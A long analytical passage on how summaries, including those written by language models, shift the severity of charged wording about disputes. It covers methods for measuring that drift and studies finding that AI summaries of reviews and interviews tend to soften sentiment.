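A summary may not have room for all the details behind a severity word. Suppose six details in the article support the union's word "brutal", including that the guards carried batons, struck people from behind, and kept striking them after two had fallen. A 25-word sentence might hold two of these, so the summariser must choose which to include and whether to mention that most of the injured went home the same day. These choices are emphasis framing, even if the summary uses no severity words.

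Attribution takes up words too, and can mislead when unnecessary. "The union said that 14 people suffered injuries" makes the number sound like a partisan claim, even if the hospital has confirmed it. When space is short, a reasonable compromise is to keep the one or two details that most affect how bad the event seems, and to attribute one severity word to whoever had the best grounds for choosing it. In the port dispute, that would be the inspectorate's "excessive force".

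### Loaded and conflicting sources

Attribution works well for an openly partisan source. "The union's leaflet describes a brutal attack by guards" is faithful to the leaflet and adds no judgement by the summariser. Attribution works less well for a source that slants by omission. If the leaflet doesn't mention that a guard's wrist was broken, no wording in a summary of the leaflet will restore that fact. A summariser who knows about the injury can add it in a separate sentence, but should say that it comes from elsewhere.

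When two sources disagree, a compromise between their descriptions can be inaccurate. "Brutal attack" and "regrettable scuffle" might average out at "violent clash", which neither party said and the evidence may not support. Following the majority can also mislead, because five outlets that print the same press release supply only one piece of evidence between them. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) includes a prompt for summarising several news articles that addresses this problem. If the articles conflict on an important fact, such as the number of casualties or an actor's motives, the prompt instructs the model to give both versions with a brief attribution, and not to silently adopt the one that most sources repeat.

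### Findings and legal terms

An official finding is some evidence for a severity word, but only on the question the body examined. The inspectorate's finding against three guards does not show that the guards started the fight, or that the others behaved well. Official statements are also not always the best available record. A report by independent inspectors who heard both sides and published their evidence deserves much more weight than one by a firm the company hired to clear its name.

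Legal terms need particular care because the right wording changes as a case proceeds. If prosecutors charge a guard with assault, a summary can say that they accuse the guard of assault. If a judge then bars the guard from the port until the trial, the summary should report that order and continue to call the assault alleged. It can state as fact that the guard committed assault only after a conviction, and it should then mention any appeal.

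A case at the International Court of Justice shows how much these stages can matter. In March 1993, Bosnia and Herzegovina accused Yugoslavia of genocide. The next month, the court provisionally ordered Yugoslavia to do all it could to prevent genocide, but said it could not yet make definitive findings about the facts or who was responsible. In its final judgment in 2007, the court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995. It also found that Serbia, which had taken Yugoslavia's place in the case, had not committed genocide itself but had failed in its duties to prevent it and to punish those responsible.

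"Court finds genocide" would have been a false summary in 1993, when the case began. After the judgment, "alleged genocide at Srebrenica" would have been too weak, "court finds that Serbia committed genocide" would have been false, and "court clears Serbia" would have left out the breaches the court found. But the case took 14 years, and many disputes never reach a court. Without a ruling, a summary can still report the killings as fact and say who calls them genocide and on what grounds.

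A summary that hedges an accusation should still make clear what the person is accused of. One article in Park and colleagues' collection reported that a man in Cagliari had persuaded his ex-partner to come to his home and "then allegedly raped her". In a model's story, again narrated by a neutral observer, their conversation escalated "into an alleged sexual assault". The sentence keeps the hedge, which is all the presumption of innocence requires, but it also replaces rape with a broader term and omits who allegedly committed the act.

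### When one side did far worse

Suppose that at another port the pickets threw two bottles and the guards fired into the crowd, killing nine people. "Violence on both sides left nine dead" is true, but many readers will picture two groups fighting on roughly equal terms. Readers might rate an accurate description of the bottle-throwing 3 out of 10 for severity, an accurate description of the shooting 9, and the word "violence" about 5. Using "violence" for both acts would then remove the six-point difference between them. Although the sentence may look even-handed, parity requires similar words only when the acts themselves are similar.

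Writing "violence on both sides" when one side's conduct was much worse resembles what critics of journalism call false balance. Terzian's *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* describes false balance as improperly portraying a conflict of viewpoints as a dispute between epistemic equals, meaning sides with equally good grounds for what they believe. The stock example is a news report that gives a climate scientist and a climate sceptic equal weight. False balance in this sense misrepresents the quality of each side's evidence, whereas "violence on both sides" hides a difference in conduct. A summary can make either mistake without the other, because the side that behaved worse is sometimes right about a disputed fact.

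In both cases the summariser can include the weaker side while showing what evidence, if any, supports each account. For example, this sentence reports both positions without making them look equally well supported: "Investigators who reviewed the footage found that guards fired without warning; the company, which released no evidence, said they acted in self-defence."

A rule against false balance could give a summariser an excuse for any slant. Someone who dislikes the guards could decide that they did worse and describe their conduct more harshly. Two checks limit this risk. Harsher wording must rest on specific details or findings in the record, and the summariser must ask whether the wording would stay the same if the parties changed places.

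A different answer is to let the two sides decide. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral response by how much people on each side approve of it. The definition first excludes any response if another would raise one side's average approval without lowering the other's. Of those that remain, the neutral response is the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' average approval, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

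They tested this on 20 American political issues with 7,434 participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, responses that gave each side a short paragraph had an average approval of 0.68 from the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 from the more liberal side. Responses written from one side's perspective did only slightly better with that side, at about 0.75. The two-sided response came closest to the definition on 60% of the issues, far more often than any of the seven alternatives.

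This is encouraging for political questions, but Stray and colleagues chose issues that depend on values, such as whether to favour carbon taxes, rather than factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. Disputes usually involve both values and facts. A summary that includes the inspectorate's finding might get 0.8 from union members and 0.4 from managers, while one that only mentions a "clash" gets 0.6 from each. If these are the only candidates, the definition selects the "clash" version, and the company benefits because its managers dislike a true statement. Stray and colleagues expect that the need to satisfy opposing sides will encourage factual responses, but they leave factual controversies to future work. Some participants who disliked the two-sided responses complained of the kind of false balance that this example would produce.

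### Matching the standard to the task

For a summary of one document, fidelity is the best main standard, provided the summary names the document. A manager who asks for a summary of the union's leaflet wants to know what the union alleges and how strongly, and can't learn that if the model has toned down the language. There is a good argument for accuracy instead when the summary will circulate on its own, for example in search results, because many readers will never open the leaflet and will treat the summary as an account of the event. Even then, it is better to add a sentence about what the inspectorate found than to silently correct the union's language.

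A summary of several documents should keep each description as strong as it was in its source and attribute it to that source. Parity should apply to the words the summariser adds to connect the descriptions. Users who supply a dozen documents may prefer a single answer to a list of positions. The model can reasonably give one if one of the documents is a finding by a body that examined the evidence, but not if the model would only be counting how many sources use each word.

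A summary of an event should aim for accuracy and attribute any judgement that the record leaves open. The main alternative, in the spirit of Weber, is to stay neutral throughout. Aiming for accuracy means somebody has to decide which record is best, and a company whose chatbot serves supporters of both sides has good reason not to want that job. But it can't avoid the job entirely, because even a writer who uses no evaluative words has to choose between "clash" and "attack" and decide which injuries to mention, and can't do either well without a view of what happened.

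People seldom say which of these tasks they have in mind. Someone who pastes in the union's leaflet and types "What happened at the port?" might want the union's account or the truth. If the model only condenses the leaflet, it presents an allegation as fact. It can avoid this by opening with "According to the union's leaflet".

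## How the strength of wording is measured

Fidelity, accuracy and parity all compare one strength of wording with another, so checking a summary against them requires giving phrases like "brutal attack" and "regrettable scuffle" numerical scores. Researchers' tools for this range from word lists that cost almost nothing to panels of paid readers. Most existing tools measure emotion or bias, which overlap with severity but are not the same.

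### Word lists with scores

The simplest method is to look up each word's score in a list. The best-known lists cover valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a word is), arousal (how calm or excited) and dominance (how much power or control it suggests). *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) traces these dimensions to research that Osgood and colleagues published in 1957. They had people rate words on scales between pairs of opposites, and found that evaluation, potency and activity accounted for much of the variation. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) describes lists of about 1,000, 14,000 and 20,000 English words.

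None of the three dimensions measures severity. The words with the highest arousal in the 14,000-word list by Warriner and colleagues include "sex", "gun" and "insanity", according to *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024). Low valence comes closer to severity, and "rapist" scores 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 9. But raters were instructed to report how they felt while reading each word, according to the instructions reproduced in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024). A word like "bereavement" can make readers feel terrible without implying that anyone did anything wrong.

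Valence and arousal also overlap. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) notes that very pleasant and very unpleasant words both tend to have high arousal. *Ousiometrics* (2021) criticizes this overlap and proposes power, danger and structure as better dimensions. Danger sounds closer to severity than arousal does, but it doesn't measure blame, since a storm is dangerous without being anyone's fault.

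Scoring a whole text requires a rule for combining the scores of its words. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions* adds up the scores of all the listed words, counting repeats, and divides by the number of words in the text. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints*, instead had a language model pick out the words that showed an attitude, and added up their scores. The valence total was 3.78 for news articles, 2.34 for summaries by experts, and 2.88 for summaries by a model they had trained to be neutral.

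Liu and colleagues treat lower totals as a sign of neutrality, but a shorter text usually has a lower total because it has fewer words to add up. Averages can make a shorter text look stronger instead. Suppose a 400-word article contains four strong words and a 20-word summary keeps one of them. The number of strong words falls by three-quarters, but their share of the text rises from 1% to 5%. The total would indicate softening and the average strengthening, even if the summary describes the guards' conduct exactly as the article did.

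Adding up valence scores causes another problem, because more unpleasant words have lower scores. On the 0-to-1 scale that Liu and colleagues use, "blow" scores 0.32 and "desperately" scores 0.083. If their total for negative words is the sum of these scores, as their description suggests, replacing a mildly unpleasant word with a very unpleasant one lowers the total and makes the text look more neutral.

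Even a word list designed to measure severity would have trouble with context. "The guards were brutal" and "the guards were not brutal" contain the same severity word, and so does a sentence that quotes the union calling the guards brutal. Lists of single words also have no entry for "excessive force", the most important phrase in the port dispute.

Researchers can save time by having a model write the list of words and their intensity scores. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Scalar-Intensity Language to Structural Polarization with Validated Signed-Network Measures*, did this for Reddit discussions of Brexit. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the same prompt five times, asking for about 100 words with scores between 0 and 1. The prompt fixed ten scores, such as 0.3 for "somewhat" and 0.85 for "extremely". The five lists had 100 to 139 words each, and only 44 words appeared in all of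 them.

Despite these differences, the lists mostly agreed about which months had the most exchanges containing any listed word, with an average correlation of 0.80 between lists. They agreed less about words scoring 0.9 or more. Guo and colleagues also found that, whichever list they used, intense words in general were more common in months when the discussion was more polarised. For the most extreme words, the correlation with polarisation was slightly negative with four lists and slightly positive with the fifth. This is a problem for studying disputes, since words like "massacre" and "atrocity" belong at the top of the scale, where the lists were least reliable.

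### Best–worst scaling

People find it hard to say whether "vicious" deserves a 7 or an 8, but easier to say whether it is stronger than "rough". Best–worst scaling relies on such comparisons. Participants see four phrases at a time and pick the strongest and the weakest. Each phrase appears in several sets, and its score is

score = (times chosen strongest − times chosen weakest) / times shown

If "vicious" appears 20 times, and people choose it as the strongest phrase 12 times and as the weakest twice, it scores (12 − 2) / 20 = 0.5. Scores run from −1, for a phrase that people always choose as the weakest, to 1. The method is efficient because choosing the strongest and weakest of four phrases settles the order of five of the six possible pairs, as *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) points out. If A is the strongest and D the weakest, only the order of B and C remains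 unknown.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best–worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale. They collected the same number of answers with each method to measure how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. To test reliability, they randomly split each method's answers into halves and correlated the two resulting rankings. The average correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale.

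The advantage was much larger for positive phrases containing a negative word and a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17. Descriptions of disputes often contain similar constructions, such as "did not use excessive force". Kiritchenko and Mohammad also found that three best–worst answers per phrase were about as reliable as ten ratings. A study of 200 acts, each described once in the source and once in the summary, would therefore need about 1,200 answers instead of 4,000.

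The resulting scores help show which changes readers would notice. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, estimate that the smallest perceptible difference is about 0.07. For smaller differences, they could not be confident that people would agree more often than chance on which phrase was more positive. "Severe" scored −0.833 and "increasingly difficult" −0.583, a gap that people notice easily. Adding a degree modifier such as "very" or "fairly" to a negative word changed its score by only 0.166 on average, and roughly a third of the changes were too small to perceive. This is further evidence that a summary can often drop "very" without sounding milder.

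Modal verbs such as "might" had a larger effect, making negative words 0.238 points less negative on average. But "might" makes an injury less certain, not less severe. People who rate how negative a phrase sounds evidently combine certainty and severity, so a study of severity should ask something like "If this is true, how bad was the conduct?"

Best–worst scores are also only relative. People shown four atrocities still have to choose one as the weakest, and a phrase that scores −0.5 among war crimes may be far stronger than one that scores 0.5 among office quarrels. So to measure drift, researchers need to put wording from the sources and the summaries in the same pool. The WASSA task used the method on whole tweets, so the method can handle short sentences, but comparing four long descriptions of a clash would be tiring.

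### Sentiment classifiers

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels a text as positive, negative or neutral, usually after training on thousands of examples. It processes whole sentences, so it handles "not brutal" better than a word list does. But three labels are too coarse to measure severity. "The clash caused serious injuries" and "the clash caused catastrophic injuries" are both negative, so a summary could replace "serious" with "catastrophic" without changing the label.

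Many classifiers also output a probability for each label, but this measures the classifier's confidence in the label rather than the strength of the wording. A mildly negative text can be labelled negative with a probability of 0.98, and "The food was bad" might score higher than a dry official account of a killing. Some classifiers predict a grade from one to five instead, which helps, but those trained on product reviews may not grade descriptions of violence sensibly.

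A single label for a whole text also doesn't show whose conduct sounds bad. "A guard hit a picket" and "a picket hit a guard" are equally negative. To compare the two sides, researchers have to split the text into descriptions of separate acts and then classify each one.

Training a classifier on bias rather than sentiment solves only part of the problem. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) used about 15,000 posts about the war in Gaza, each with one of seven labels, such as "unbiased" or "biased against Palestine". The best trained classifier matched the human annotators' label for 77% of test posts. But the models relied too much on whether individual words were positive or negative, and had trouble telling the views of people quoted in a text from those of its author. A tool with the second weakness might give the same score to "the union called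 it a brutal attack" and "it was a brutal attack".

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is more flexible, because researchers can ask it almost any question. They could give it a sentence about the port dispute and ask it to rate how severe the guards' conduct sounds from 0 to 100, ignoring how certain the claim is and who makes it. The model will nearly always return a number, but that number may not match how severe readers would find the sentence. A model that uses "incident" and "attack" almost interchangeably in summaries may also give them similar scores.

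Tabach's experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 gives some reason for this concern, because ten degree modifiers produced only five typical allocations of working time. The model mostly got the order right, with a rank correlation of 0.845 between the expected strength of the words and its numbers, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the numbers depended heavily on context. When Tabach told the model that the current allocation was 0% or 5%, its numbers for the weaker and stronger words differed by about 40 percentage points. When the current allocation was 75%, it chose 80% for all ten words.

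A judge that is given the source's rating before it scores the summary might be just as sensitive to that number, so scoring each text separately is safer. However, Tabach's model was allocating time, not rating descriptions, and the experiment had no trial without a modifier and no people doing the same task for comparison. Researchers can test a judge directly by including pairs with an obvious difference, such as "slightly injured" and "critically injured", among the real material.

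Another check is whether several judges agree. Counting how often they give the same answer is misleading, because raters who use one label most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two readers label 100 acts as "severe" or "not severe" and agree on 80 of them. If each uses "severe" half the time, they would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If each uses "severe" for 80 of the acts, they would agree on 68 by chance, and kappa is only 0.375. For ordered scales, a weighted version of kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

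Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff recommended relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between about 0.67 and 0.8.

Recent model judges fell well short of that when they rated political neutrality. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) covers articles about 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral each rated every article on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" the politician to "strongly biased in favor". Alpha was 0.418 for the Wikipedia articles, 0.375 for the Grokipedia articles and 0.403 overall. Weighted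 kappa for pairs of judges ranged from 0.36 for Claude and DeepSeek to 0.62 for Claude and Grok.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in strictness. Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 86.9%, so results from a single judge could have suggested either that most articles were biased or that very few were. All four judges gave the same rating to 24% of the articles, but their ratings were within one point of each other for 88%. All four rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia.

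If a judge is consistently harsh, its scores for the source and the summary will both be too high by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other to measure drift removes the error. Subtraction does not remove differences in sensitivity between judges. The gap in average bias between the two encyclopedias was 0.24 points according to Claude but only 0.04 according to Grok. Two judges might similarly agree that a summary softened the description of the guards' conduct but disagree by a factor of six about how much.

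Vlahos and colleagues did not compare the ratings with human ones, and the slant of a biography is vaguer than the severity of an act. Other comparisons between models and people have had mixed results. Banik and colleagues cite work on conversational safety by Movva and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4's ratings tracked the average human rating more closely than the median human annotator's did. In Banik and colleagues' own study, the three human annotators agreed with one another at kappas of 0.65 to 0.68, while GPT-5 without guidance agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.338. GPT-5 did substantially better once the prompt defined each label.

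Asking narrower questions may also help. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if summaries of BBC news articles in eight languages other than English were faithful. When a large Qwen model answered a single question, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries) was about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 75% when the model answered a series of narrower questions and a small network, trained on English examples, combined the answers. A model judging summaries of disputes could likewise answer separate questions about severity, certainty and attribution. However, the study did not test severity, and a judge that is wrong about a quarter of the time is unreliable for any single summary.

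### Panels of readers

Strength of wording depends on readers' impressions, so the most direct way to measure it is to ask readers. Other tools are only as good as their match with readers' answers. The main difficulty is that readers differ, especially about conflicts where they favor one side.

Zaghouani, Jarrar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives*, give an idea of how much annotators disagree about bias. They collected the posts about Gaza that Banik and colleagues later used, and 16 teams with 85 annotators labelled some or all of them for bias. Agreement, measured by average kappa, was 0.445 between members of the same team and 0.219 between members of different teams. One post stated, in translation, that "the massacre of civilians continues" in Gaza. Of the teams, 56% considered it biased against Israel, 31% unbiased and 13% biased against Palestine.

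Training people to agree did not solve this. Members of the most consistent team agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.788, but with other teams at only 0.277. They had learned to apply the same rules, which other teams did not share. High agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence that its ratings reflect what ordinary readers would think, particularly if the researchers trained the panel.

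Agreement was harder to reach because each team wrote its own guidelines and annotators often had to rely on machine translations. The question was also difficult, since judging whether "massacre" is biased requires a view of what happened. Rating how severe the word sounds does not, so people on opposite sides might both rate it at 95 out of 100 and disagree only about whether it was the right word. If so, severity ratings should be more consistent than bias labels. Kappa was low partly because the seven labels had no order, so every disagreement counted in full. Vlahos and colleagues used a weighted kappa that gave their model judges credit for near misses, so their higher figures do not show that models agree more than people do.

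A panel for the port dispute should include union sympathisers, company sympathisers and people with no view, and researchers should report each group's average as well as the overall one. Replacing "guards" and "pickets" with "group A" and "group B" would reduce the influence of loyalty but also remove information about the parties' roles, which may matter, so collecting ratings with both sets of labels would be useful.

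Panels of readers are too slow and expensive to rate every summary a chatbot produces. A sensible compromise is to have readers rate a few hundred descriptions, check an LLM judge against their ratings, and use the judge for the rest only if it reproduces the differences readers found between sources and summaries. A judge could rank acts in the right order and still miss those differences.

### Averages, sizes and slopes

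Suppose a panel has rated the wording for the same *n* acts in the sources (*s*) and in the summaries (*w*), on a scale from 0 to 100. There are three useful ways to summarise the drift, *w* − *s*:

mean drift = Σ(*w* − *s*) / *n*

mean absolute drift = Σ|*w* − *s*| / *n*

slope = Σ(*s* − *s̄*)(*w* − *w̄*) / Σ(*s* − *s̄*)²

Here Σ means "add up over all the acts", and *s̄* and *w̄* are the averages of *s* and *w*. Mean drift shows whether the summaries are stronger or weaker overall than the sources. Mean absolute drift shows how far the wording moved on average, regardless of direction. The slope comes from the best-fitting straight line through a plot of summary strength against source strength. It shows how much the summary's strength rises, on average, for each extra point of strength in the source.

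| Act | Source | Summary | Drift | Absolute drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shove | 30 | 45 | +15 | 15 |
| A punch | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| A beating with a baton | 90 | 75 | −15 | 15 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 0 | 10 |

In this example, the summaries make the shove sound worse than it did in the source and the beating sound milder. These changes cancel out in the mean drift, which is 0, so reporting only that figure would hide them. Mean absolute drift is 10 because it counts changes in both directions. The differences from the average are −30, 0 and 30 for the sources and −15, 0 and 15 for the summaries, so the slope is (450 + 0 + 450) / (900 + 0 + 900) = 0.5. This slope indicates compression, because the summaries keep only half of the difference between mild and severe acts.

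A slope of 1 doesn't guarantee fidelity either. If every summary were 20 points stronger than its source, the slope would be 1 and the mean drift would be 20. Researchers should report all three figures, and preferably the plot, because a straight line can hide cases where a model matches its sources up to a point but doesn't use the strongest words.

### The party gap

The party gap is the mean drift for one side minus the mean drift for the other. If the mean drift is −10 for the guards' acts and +5 for the pickets', the party gap is −10 − 5 = −15, so the summaries have moved the comparison 15 points in the guards' favour. The overall mean drift would make this shift look trivial, because it is only −2.5 if each side committed the same number of acts.

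A model that compresses the strength of everyone's conduct in the same way can produce a party gap without favouring either party. In the table above, the strength of each summary is 30 plus half the strength of its source. If the guards' acts average 80 in the sources and the pickets' average 50, the summaries will average 70 and 55, which are drifts of −10 and +5.

The gap would still matter to readers, because the side that behaved worse would look better than it should. But the remedy depends on the cause. A model that compresses needs to use the whole scale, while a model that favours guards needs to treat guards and pickets alike. To separate the two, researchers can compare acts that the sources describe equally strongly, or fit

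*w* = *a* + *b* × *s* + *c* × guard

where "guard" is 1 for acts by guards and 0 for acts by pickets. The number *b* measures compression and *c* is the party gap that remains at a given source strength. In this example, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0. A swap test, which exchanges only the parties' identities, is a more direct check, because the source's severity words stay the same.

### Noise in the ratings

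Random errors in ratings can make a perfectly faithful model appear to compress. Suppose readers happen to rate one source too high. If different readers rate the summary, their ratings will probably not contain the same mistake, so the summary will seem to have softened the wording. A source that readers rated too low will seem to have gained strength. Both errors flatten the line. If *V* is the variance of the true source strengths, a measure of how widely they differ, and *E* is the variance of the errors in the source ratings, then on average in a large sample

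measured slope = true slope × *V* / (*V* + *E*)

For acts that vary as much as the three in the table, *V* is 600. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, *E* is 100, and a faithful model with a true slope of 1 will have a measured slope of about 0.86. Averaging four readers' ratings cuts *E* to 25 and raises the measured slope to 0.96.

Even the same person often rates a word differently the second time. Kiritchenko and Mohammad asked people to rate 180 words and phrases twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. The second rating differed in 37% of cases, by an average of 1.27 points on a nine-point scale.

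Researchers can also use repeated ratings to correct the slope. If two separate groups rate the same sources, the correlation between the groups' average ratings estimates *V* / (*V* + *E*), called the reliability. Dividing the measured slope by this reliability estimates the true slope. With a reliability of 0.8, a measured slope of 0.8 becomes 1, so noise in the ratings explains all of the apparent compression. A measured slope of 0.5 becomes 0.625, so most of the compression is real.

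The correction must use the reliability for the acts being studied. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's figures come from words that range from very positive to very negative, and such large differences are easy to rate consistently. Sources that all describe serious violence have a smaller *V*, and therefore a lower reliability, even if readers are just as careful. The correction also assumes that the errors are independent. If the same people rate the source and the summary, they may make the same mistake in both, which pushes the slope towards 1 and can hide compression. It is better to assign readers at random so that nobody sees both versions of an act.

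Noise affects mean absolute drift too. If the average rating for each text has an error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the ratings of two identical texts will differ by about 5.6 points on average. Researchers can measure how much of the drift is noise by including some "summaries" that copy the source's wording exactly. Random errors do not bias mean drift, so it is the most robust of the three figures, though it is also the least informative.

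### Calibration against the source and against the record

All of these figures measure a summary against its source, but a summary can match its source perfectly and still mislead if the source exaggerates. Researchers therefore need to distinguish calibration against the source from calibration against the record. For the first, they check whether a summary uses a word like "severe" only where the source was equally strong. For the second, they count how many of the acts that the summary calls "severe" an informed panel would also call severe. The panel has to examine the best available record rather than rate the wording.

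Suppose a model's summaries call 50 acts "severe". The sources used equally strong language for 45 (90%) of them, but the informed panel considers only 30 (60%) severe. The model is faithful to its sources, which account for most of the exaggeration. That exaggeration counts as a fault in the model if the task calls for accuracy rather than fidelity.

Calibration against the record can also differ between the parties. Perhaps 30 of the 50 acts were by guards and 20 by pickets, and the panel considers 24 of the guards' acts and 6 of the pickets' acts severe. "Severe" is then right 80% of the time for guards and 30% for pickets. The party gap could still be zero, because it compares summaries only with their sources, and the sources may already have described the pickets more harshly.

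A model could get a perfect score on this measure by calling one massacre "severe" and everything else an "incident". Researchers should therefore also count how many of the acts that the panel considers severe are described as severe in the summaries.

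## Evidence that summaries soften charged language

When language models summarise product reviews, they often make both praise and complaints more neutral. The evidence that they also tone down news is weaker. Most of the relevant experiments measured sentiment or moral language rather than severity, so they are only a rough guide to how a model would summarise a phrase like "brutal attack".

### Changes of tone in interviews and reviews

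*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on summaries of 1,000 interviews from CNN and the American radio network NPR, and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every source and every summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from its source's for 22% to 26% of the interviews, depending on the model. For the reviews, the figure was about 15% with three of the models and 34.5% with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model.

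The table shows the most common changes, as percentages of all the summaries each model wrote.

| Model | Interviews: negative to neutral | Interviews: neutral to negative | Reviews: negative to neutral | Reviews: neutral to negative | Reviews: positive to neutral | Reviews: neutral to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11.2 | 8.6 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.9 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
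| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.9 | 7.7 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.1 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 1.6 |

In the interviews, between 8.9% and 13.1% of summaries went from negative to neutral, depending on the model, and between 7.3% and 8.6% went from neutral to negative. Every model softened the language more often than it sharpened it, but only Phi-3-mini did so by a wide margin. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's would occur about 7% of the time, and one as large as Phi-3-mini's would almost never occur.

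The reviews give much clearer evidence of softening. Negative reviews became neutral roughly five to nine times as often as neutral ones became negative, and positive reviews also tended to become neutral.

### What errors and base rates could explain

Some of these changes are probably labeling errors by GPT-4o-mini. Alessa and colleagues checked its labels on 500 Amazon reviews, where they matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time, but did not check them on interviews. Each comparison depends on two labels, so if the errors were independent, a summary that kept the tone would still appear to change it about 15% of the time (1 − 0.92² ≈ 0.15). That is close to the rate measured for three of the four models on reviews.

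The errors are probably not independent, since a review that mixes praise and criticism is hard to label, whether in full or in summary. One customer called a tablet "fun" and "useful", complained about its storage, battery and speakers, and decided to return it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5-turbo's summary of it negative. The summary omitted some of the praise, which may explain the difference, but it is at least as plausible that GPT-4o-mini mislabelled the review.

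Random errors should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other, because the judge would mislabel sources and summaries equally often. They could therefore account for much of the change in both directions in interviews, but not for the strong shift towards neutral in reviews. A consistent error might explain that shift, for example if the judge tends to label short, dry texts neutral.

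It is hard to tell how prone a model is to soften, because Alessa and colleagues report percentages of all summaries and do not give the number of sources with each label. Suppose a model turns 100 negative interviews neutral and 80 neutral ones negative. If it started with 400 negative interviews and 600 neutral ones, it softened 25% of the negative ones and sharpened 13% of the neutral ones. If it started with 700 negative and 300 neutral, it softened 14% and sharpened 27%, so it is more prone to sharpen. In both cases, there are 20 fewer negative summaries than negative sources.

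The study also has no human baseline. A peer reviewer of a revised version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), objected that people might change the tone just as often, and that some changes are reasonable editing. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a review should keep the customer's judgement, and that companies use models at a scale where human summarisers aren't an option. That is a fair defence of measuring the changes, but without human summaries, nobody can tell whether these models soften language because of how developers trained them or because shortening any text softens it somewhat.

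The four models are old and mostly small. At another reviewer's request, Alessa and colleagues added two models from 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma-3-27B. These changed the label even more often, at 45.9% and 41.9% for interviews and 27.8% and 26.5% for reviews. Including them raised the overall average from 21.86% to 26.42%, the figure in the published version (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025). The replies to reviewers don't break these changes down by direction, so the newer models may have sharpened more, softened more or both. The two added models are also far less capable than the leading models of late 2026.

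Simple remedies helped in some cases and made things worse in others. When told to preserve the original sentiment, Phi-3-mini changed it less often on reviews (25.5%, down from 34.5%), but Llama-3.2-3B changed it more often (24.0%, up from 14.9%). Another remedy made negative words less likely as the model wrote. With Llama-3-8B, it lowered the rate of sentiment change slightly on reviews, from 14.5% to 13.6%, but raised it on interviews, from 21.9% to 24.9%. A method like that could easily soften the inspectorate's findings in a summary of the port dispute.

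### Shoppers and hotel guests

The published version also includes an experiment on buying decisions, in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of them (UC San Diego, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*). People who read summaries said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases, compared with 52.3% for those who read the reviews (Live Science, *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*). UC San Diego describes this as customers being "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is about 31 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 60%.

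However, the experiment used only summaries that wrongly presented a neutral or negative review as positive. The original four models made that mistake in about 4% of review summaries. The result shows that a rare and serious mistake can change people's decisions, not that AI summaries in general make people buy things. In the port dispute, a comparable mistake would be a summary in which the inspectorate praised the guards, which is far worse than replacing "brutal" with "violent".

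Summaries that a company has published may soften complaints more consistently. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries for 905 American hotels with 96,630 guest reviews. They used VADER, a program that adds up scores for the words in a text and converts the total to a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was larger for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. The summaries' scores also varied less than the reviews' scores, so good and bad hotels looked more alike.

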